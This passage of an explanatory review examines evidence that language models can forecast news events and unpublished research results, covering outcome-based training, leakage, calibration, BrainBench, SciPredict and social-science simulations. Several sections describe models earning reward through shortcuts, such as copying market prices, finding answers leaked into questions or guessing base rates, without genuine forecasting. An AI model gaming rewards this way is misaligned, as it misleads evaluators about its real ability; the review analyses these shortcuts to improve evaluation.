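| Turtel and colleagues, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 110,000, mostly machine-written | 1,265 from Polymarket, all later than the training questions | 0.215 | 0.192 |
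| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3, 32 billion | 5,120, machine-written | 293 from Metaculus, from February 2025 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| The same | Qwen3, 32 billion | 5,120 | 500 machine-written, from February 2025 | 0.243 | 0.198 |

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves* has the most informative control. The researchers trained another copy of each model on the same pairs of forecasts but chose the preferred forecast at random. The Phi-4 copy scored 0.214 and the DeepSeek copy 0.212, both significantly worse than the copies trained on real outcomes. The extra text therefore explains at most about a third of Phi-4's improvement and none of DeepSeek's.

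*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* is the only experiment in the table that compared a model with human forecasts. The trained model scored 0.192, where lower is better, and the Polymarket price from the same moment scored 0.151. Training had improved the model's score by only 0.023. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, which was not significantly worse than the trained model, but combining seven forecasts from a close variant of the trained model did beat o1 significantly. The trained models made money in simulated trades, but so did the untrained one.

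*Future-as-Label* reports the largest improvement, but before outcome training the model was barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Leakage is also possible, because the test questions start in February 2025 and Qwen3 came out that April with no stated training cutoff. If Qwen3's original training data included some of the outcomes, outcome training could have taught it to recall such information more readily. Its poor score beforehand suggests that it wasn't already recalling the outcomes.

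The lead researchers in all three experiments work at Lightning Rod Labs, which has its own system for generating this kind of training data. The company has published the *Future-as-Label* model and data, so others can check the result. Some other claims are harder to assess. For example, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a report from the start-up Mantic that training a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions notably improved its results on a Metaculus benchmark.

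In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) took more care to prevent leakage. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that another model had written from news articles published up to April 2025. They used the same method to produce questions for a later period, such as whom Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by July 17, 2025. The 302 test questions resolved between May and August 2025, after Qwen3's release, and the model could read only archived articles from at least a month before the resolution date. For each question, the model had to name an answer and give the probability *q* that the answer was correct. A correct answer scored 1 − (1 − *q*)² and an incorrect one scored −*q*².

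The trained model scored better than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters. It also gave the right answer more often than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, though less often than some other large models. These results are good evidence that training on outcomes improves forecasts, but they don't show whether the model's forecasts reflected anything that human forecasters didn't know.

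### Better calibration or better judgement

A model that gives a 90% probability to events that happen 70% of the time could improve its score just by becoming less confident. Expected calibration error measures this problem. To calculate it, a tester sorts the forecasts into ten groups by probability, finds the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps.

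Miscalibration adds the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies to the Brier score. If the gaps are about the same size in every group, this is roughly the square of the calibration error. On the Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*, training cut the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104, so its square fell from 0.047 to 0.011. By this rough estimate, better calibration accounts for 0.036 of the 0.068 improvement in the Brier score, or a little over half. For the model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, the calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.054, which by the same estimate accounts for about a fifth of the improvement.

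The rest would come from telling likely events from unlikely ones, though this may not take much insight into each case. For example, one Polymarket question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. A model could learn that speakers seldom reach such targets and give all these questions low probabilities. That would separate them from questions with more even odds without using any information about the particular event.

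The training method in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves* favours extreme forecasts because it rewards whichever forecast is closer to the outcome, however small the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation causes the same problem. The share of DeepSeek's forecasts within about 22 points of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%, while the share with a Brier score worse than 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Making overly cautious forecasts more extreme could have a similar effect, so these figures don't show that the model got better at ranking events by likelihood.

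Chandak and colleagues' open-ended questions better separate gains in accuracy from gains in calibration, because recalibrating a probability can't change which answer the model gives. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 such questions raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%. However, a model can also become more accurate by guessing more often instead of answering "Unknown". When the reward depended only on the probability score, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

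### Questions unlike the training questions

Chandak and colleagues found that improvements from outcome training often did not carry over to other kinds of questions, although they should if the training taught general forecasting skill. Training on yes-or-no questions from Manifold hardly improved open-ended forecasts, and training on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus. They therefore included both kinds in the final training set.

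That final model became better calibrated on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning that don't involve the future. This suggests it had learned something general about when to be unsure, which is useful but doesn't require information that people lack. Its forecasts of events up to 2028 also became somewhat more consistent overall, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite became less consistent, with violations on one measure rising by 46%.

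Han and colleagues found broader improvement in a live experiment. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) points out that earlier outcome training had mostly given models a fixed set of evidence, so the models could not learn what to search for. In FutureWorld, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters searched the web themselves. Each evening they received 500 yes-or-no questions about the next day, and a day later the system scored their forecasts and updated the models. It dropped questions whose answers were not yet available, about 36% of them over five days.

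After eight days of training, all three models forecast more accurately and were better calibrated. They also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. No outcome could have leaked because the test was live.

But the models could visit Polymarket, Metaculus and similar sites. Market prices are accurate, so outcome training rewards a model for finding and copying them. A model could also look up a weather forecast to answer one of the questions, whether the high in Dallas would be 84–85°F. Han and colleagues did not measure how much the models relied on other people's forecasts, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to copy them.

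Training on outcomes can also help with narrow technical subjects. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on fewer than 1,000 records of AI training runs, and the model matched Claude Opus 5 at predicting how a model's error would change during training. A small model trained on relevant outcomes can evidently make up for a large difference in general ability.

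### Leaks between training questions

Training on many questions from the same period creates another kind of leakage. Suppose two questions have an as-of date of January 2024. One asks who will win that year's US presidential election, and the other asks who will win the Republican primaries. If the model trains on the election question first, it may learn that Donald Trump won. It can then infer that he also won the primaries and earn a high reward without forecasting.

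Ordering the questions by resolution date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues explain that the model then gets practice only at forecasting a short way ahead. By the time it reaches the election question, it has already trained on outcomes from the spring and summer, so it is no longer forecasting from January.

Researchers disagree about how much the repetition and order of training questions matter. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions caused severe overfitting as the model "learns the future". Chandak and colleagues trained on each question five times and found no notable difference between date order and random order. Each of their questions came from a different article and most asked for a name or a place, so one answer may have revealed less about the others.

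These leaks waste training, but they don't directly inflate a test score if all the test events come later. Outcomes from the training period can still help with the test. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves*, the last training question resolved on December 15, 2024, and the first test question resolved ten days later. If a model learned from the training outcomes that Republicans had won the November election, it would be better placed to forecast events in January. The control copies, trained on random preferences, did not get this information. Part of the lead of the models trained on outcomes may therefore come from knowing about more recent events, although all the models read news summaries for each test question.

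Related questions also make a training set less varied than its size suggests. If hundreds of questions depend on the same election, a model can earn rewards on most of them by always favouring the party that won, a habit that may fail at the next election.

A question can contain its own answer, as did over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected from their machine-written drafts. When they trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the leaks.

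### What would isolate the effect of outcomes

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on market prices instead of outcomes. After training on questions from Polymarket's 512 busiest markets, their forecasts were closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. This method directly trains a model to imitate the median forecaster, because a model that correctly forecast 50% when the market price was 70% would lose reward.

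Levy chose prices because single outcomes are noisy. He illustrated this with maths problems whose answers were between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as the percentage chance of a coin landing heads, flipped the coin, and rewarded the model for being close to the result (100 for heads, 0 for tails). After 512 examples, the coin flips had taught the model nothing useful. It solved about 65% of the problems, compared with about 67.5% when the reward depended only on the format and 75% when it depended on the real answer.

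When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions, they ended up forecasting 50% every time. He later added that his version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation, which weakens these results. The successful experiments used thousands of questions or more, so noise probably makes learning from outcomes slow rather than impossible.

Comparing these small outcome-trained models with leading models doesn't isolate the effect of outcome training, because the models also differ in size, training text and access to news. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best forecasting systems mostly relied on models without special training in forecasting, which suggests that outcome training isn't necessary for good forecasts. But as Levy points out, leading developers don't publish the details of their reinforcement learning, so nobody outside those companies can be sure that a current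 model has had no outcome training.

A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model on the same questions and news, with a different reward for each copy:

- The first copy's reward depends on the actual outcomes.
- The second copy's reward depends on the market price at the as-of date.
- The third copy's reward depends on outcomes shuffled among questions of the same type, so that it can learn how often such events happen but nothing about individual cases.

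The random preferences used as a control in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves* did not preserve how often events happened. If most Polymarket questions resolve "no", a model could have beaten that control just by learning that they do.

The tester would then give all three copies the same live questions, without showing them market prices, and use the regression from the previous section to measure how much information each copy adds. If only the copy trained on actual outcomes improved on the market price, it must have learned something from the outcomes that it could not have learned from base rates or prices. But that might only be how to pool human knowledge better than the market does.

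## Forecasts of unpublished research results

A model forecasting experimental results has less to copy than one forecasting news events. Few people bet on whether blocking a certain receptor will impair a rat's memory, so there is usually no market price to copy. The answer depends on nature, or in social science on how the participants behave. If the result came out after the training cutoff, no labeler knew it, and a tester can ask experts in the field the same question.

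Results can still be predictable from what researchers expected. Researchers mostly run experiments that they expect to work, and journals prefer to publish the ones that did. A model that always predicts the result the researchers expected may do well on published experiments even if it has learned nothing about the biology involved.

### Picking the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result. They could, for example, replace "decreases" with "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions, but they had to leave the background and methods unchanged. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one, so guessing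 scores 50%.

The 171 experts were right 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% when counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the abstract in question. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and each one beat the experts.

However, the experts' score is an average over individuals, with about five answers per abstract. If five people are each right 63.4% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 74% of the time. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so voting would improve their accuracy less, but it would probably still have narrowed the models' 18-point lead.

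The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues measured the perplexity of each version,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *t* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means that the model found the text more predictable, and the version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

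The models do not seem to have been imitating experts. If they had been, they should have had difficulty with the same abstracts, but the correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for experts was only 0.15. Five answers per abstract give a noisy measure of difficulty, which lowers that figure. The correlation between one model and another was 0.75, so the models had something in common that the experts lacked, which could have been an understanding of neuroscience or an ability to detect edited text.

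Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing each abstract's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench did not. But articles known to be in some models' training data didn't show it either, so the check would probably miss an abstract that appeared only once in a model's training data. Zhang and Stadie's planted leaks suggest that even one document can improve a forecast.

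As a better control, Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. The model also beat the experts, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

### A shortcut worked through

A test-taker can do well on a test like BrainBench by knowing which way results usually go. Suppose researchers damage a brain region in 70% of studies and stimulate one in the other 30%, then measure memory in all of them. Damage worsens memory in 85% of the damage studies, and stimulation improves it in 75% of the stimulation studies.

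| | Share of studies | Correct if the test-taker sees only the result sentence and always picks "worse" | Correct if the test-taker reads the whole abstract and assumes that damage hurts and stimulation helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Stimulation | 30% | 25% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 67% | 82% |

One crude rule scores 82%, about what the models scored on BrainBench. Using it requires no knowledge of what the damaged region does, and it gets every unexpected result wrong. If the tester balanced the set so that both outcomes were equally common within each kind of study, the rule's score would fall to 50%.

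Luo and colleagues' main check for shortcuts doesn't rule this one out. When they showed the models only the sentences that differed between the two versions of each abstract, accuracy dropped sharply, and they concluded that the models combine the result with the background and methods. But hiding the rest of the abstract also lowers the score in the invented set, from 82% to 67%, because the test-taker no longer knows whether the study involved damage or stimulation.

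Another problem is that scientists write the rest of the abstract after they know the result. If they begin by noting that little is known about how a brain region suppresses fear, they probably found that it does suppress fear. The editors left such openings unchanged, so the question could reveal the outcome even to a model that had never seen the paper.

Clumsy editing can also give the answer away, because perplexity rises with unlikely wording as well as unlikely findings. If the false result is 3 times as likely as the real one given the science, but the edited wording is 10 times less probable than the original, the model picks the real abstract because of its wording. Luo and colleagues reviewed the cases for quality, but such edits can easily go wrong. Their instructions to GPT-4, which wrote 100 extra cases, described mistakes it had made before, including changes that contradicted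 the paper's conclusion.

Experts also know that brain damage usually hurts memory, and they can spot a contradiction, so crude versions of these shortcuts don't explain why the models did better, though subtler ones might. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench. Those models processed the results before the methods, so they can't have followed the argument as a reader would. They could still have learned real regularities linking methods to findings, which hold in either direction.

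### Newer models without the answer on the page

A tester can avoid the clues in altered abstracts by asking about results directly. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions that specialists wrote about physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers published after March 31, 2025. Each question describes the set-up and asks what happened. Some questions are multiple-choice, while others require a number or a free-form explanation.

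The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of experts scored about 20%. These experts also scored far below BrainBench's experts, so much of the drop must come from the harder format. But the models no longer had a large lead over experts, so at least part of their advantage on BrainBench may have come from recognising the right answer when it was presented. Some of the newest models may have been trained on some of the papers, but that would only have raised their scores.

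The experts were much better than the models at judging which experiments they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they rated hard to foresee to about 80% on those they rated easy, while the models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever rating they gave. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between the two perplexities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. The models may therefore have contained information about their own reliability that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

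Models also made poor use of their own background knowledge. Background that experts picked from earlier papers raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while background they wrote themselves often lowered it.

### Predicting how people will answer

In social science, the outcome of an experiment is often an average of what people say. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments for their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The experiments used representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 effects in total. All were preregistered, meaning the experimenters had filed their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the analysis that worked.

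The researchers derived GPT-4's forecasts from simulated survey answers. They gave the model the profile of an invented American, including age, education, ethnicity, gender and party, along with a message from the experiment and a survey question, and had it answer as that person would. The predicted effect was the difference in average answers between conditions. For example, if simulated people who read a message rate a policy at 4.6 on average and those who did not read it rate it at 4.1, the predicted effect is 0.5.

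The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, which the working paper described as equal to or better than the accuracy of human forecasters. *Nature* published a revised version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026. It made the more modest claim that GPT-4's accuracy across 469 effects and 119,330 participants was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had found much the same for one large study of emotion and gender, where the correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

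To check whether GPT-4 had memorised the results, Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed the studies that had not been published or posted online by its training cutoff. The correlation remained high. This is a stronger check than BrainBench's compression test, because no copy of those results should have been available for training. The texts given to GPT-4 also contained fewer clues to the results than an abstract would, since the researchers had to write the messages and questions before anyone could answer them.

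However, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and a high correlation does not rule out this kind of error. Human forecasters overestimated effects in the same way, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article on the study in the German newspaper taz.

A predictor can also achieve a high correlation by identifying only which experiments have large effects. Suppose one experiment has two messages with effects of 1 and 2, and another has two with effects of 9 and 10. A model that predicts 2 and 1 for the first experiment, and 10 and 9 for the second, is wrong about which message is stronger in both experiments. Its predictions still have a correlation of 0.97 with the real effects.

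Relying on differences between experiments is harder in a megastudy, a large experiment that compares many interventions on the same outcome. On 15 megastudies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The megastudies also differed in other ways (according to taz, they included field experiments), so the drop doesn't prove that GPT-4 had relied on differences between experiments.

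Knowing the usual direction of findings also helps in social science. *The AI interviewer*, a 2026 paper on automated interviews, describes how Cui and colleagues tried to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76% of main effects, such as whether a warning makes people more careful, but only 47% of interactions, such as whether the warning works better on one group than another. Common sense is often enough to guess a main effect but is much less useful for guessing an interaction.

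Other results point to the same limit. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4 on published field experiments, and it correctly predicted about 78% of the outcomes. *Simulating Public Opinion*, a later paper, notes that GPT-4 did worse on studies about gender or outside Western countries. A model that had learned how the typical published study turns out would do worse on the same studies, but so might a model trained on less text about those subjects.

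Training on past experiments can improve these simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies left out of this training came 36% closer to the real spread of answers. However, the results of those studies may have been in the underlying model's original training text.

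GPT-4 simulated the 70 experiments after they were over, so its predictions were not made in advance, even though the study was preregistered. In August 2026, TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reported that GPT-4 had predicted scores on personality questionnaires months before 600 people filled them in. This was closer to a live test, because the answers could not have leaked. But the model was estimating how people usually describe themselves, which is easier than predicting how an untested treatment will change what they do.

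In all these tests, the outcome is what people say, so a model can get the right answer by simulating people well. In most other subjects, a model that simulates human beliefs fails where people are wrong. GPT-4 might correctly predict that a misleading message will persuade people because it is good at simulating people who believe misleading messages. Such success is useful to a social scientist but is weak evidence that the model would be right about a receptor when every expert is wrong.

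The comparison with human forecasters is more informative. The economics researcher Steve Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. So the model added something to the human forecasts, even if some of the gain came from averaging out errors. Bickley also warns that forecasting people's responses well does not imply understanding why they respond as they do.

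### Which research idea works better

The result of an AI experiment does not depend on what people say about it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had a language model read descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predict which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. They took both methods in each pair from the same paper, so that the two had been tested under the same conditions.

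They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and added a tool that searches for related papers. In every test pair, at least one method appeared after GPT-4.1's cutoff of June 1, 2024.

| Test | Pairs | System | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | 1,585 | 77.0% | not tested |
| Language-processing methods from the same set | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | not tested |

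The expert score is a majority vote of five researchers per pair, who took about nine minutes each. This is a better human baseline than BrainBench's average of individuals, but the sample of 45 pairs is small. The system got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22. If the two scores were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 27, but choosing those experts after seeing the results inflates it.

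Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues concluded that it did no better than guessing, but their scoring makes that hard to judge. The model answered each question twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers on 30% of the questions, it was right on 74% of the rest. In that case, fine-tuning may have raised its score as much by reducing its bias toward one position as by teaching it about research.

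Papers usually report that their own method beats the older ones, so a model could do well by always picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues split the test set to check for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did. They also had a language model propose hundreds of other superficial cues that might separate winning ideas from losing ones. Across the 289 they tested, the system averaged 81.3% accuracy when the cue favored the winner and 68.5% when it favored the loser. The system therefore made some use of such cues, or of something related to them, but didn't depend on them. Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out other shortcuts.

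The 33 unpublished pairs, each a new idea and its baseline, are the best protection against the system recalling results, because neither the ideas nor the results had been released online. Researchers had spent about 103 hours testing each idea. The system got 21 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues don't say how many of the new ideas won, so always picking the new idea might have scored just as well.

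Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan published a larger follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, in May 2026. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They argue that Wen and colleagues' majority vote over benchmarks can hide what each method is better at, so they asked about one benchmark at a time. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

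That result is weaker evidence about the future than its size suggests. Mule and colleagues divided their main data by idea, not by date, so the training and test ideas come from the same years, and the model may already have been trained on the test papers before fine-tuning. They also tested it on 705 pairs from other fields, drawn from papers from 2024 onwards. But the model, Qwen3-8B, came out in April 2025, so some of those papers may also have been in its training data. Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over to Wen and colleagues' independent test set.

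### Every finding was already in print

Suppose one laboratory reports that a drug lowers the level of a protein, and another reports that the same protein damages memory. Nobody has read both papers. A model trained on both could predict that the drug protects memory, and if a trial then confirmed this, the model would have been right about something no expert believed.

The model could still be pooling existing findings, since anyone who had read the two papers could have drawn the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues describe their aim similarly, saying that a model might combine noisy, related findings from more papers than a person could read.

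Pooling scattered information probably improves forecasts of research results more than forecasts of news events. Traders can make money by connecting two facts about an election, but few people are paid to connect two obscure papers, and an expert with nine minutes to answer will not find them. Beating experts on research questions may therefore be easier than beating a market, even though a model has no market price to copy.

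Failed replications would make a harder test. When a well-known finding is false, most of the published literature still supports it, so a model that repeats the literature will predict that a new experiment will confirm the finding, while a model that tracks truth would predict a failure. Ashokkumar and colleagues tried using GPT-4's predictions to identify effects that need replicating. A model could still succeed by noticing what sceptical readers notice, such as a small sample or a suspiciously large effect, so the tester would need to collect those readers' forecasts too.
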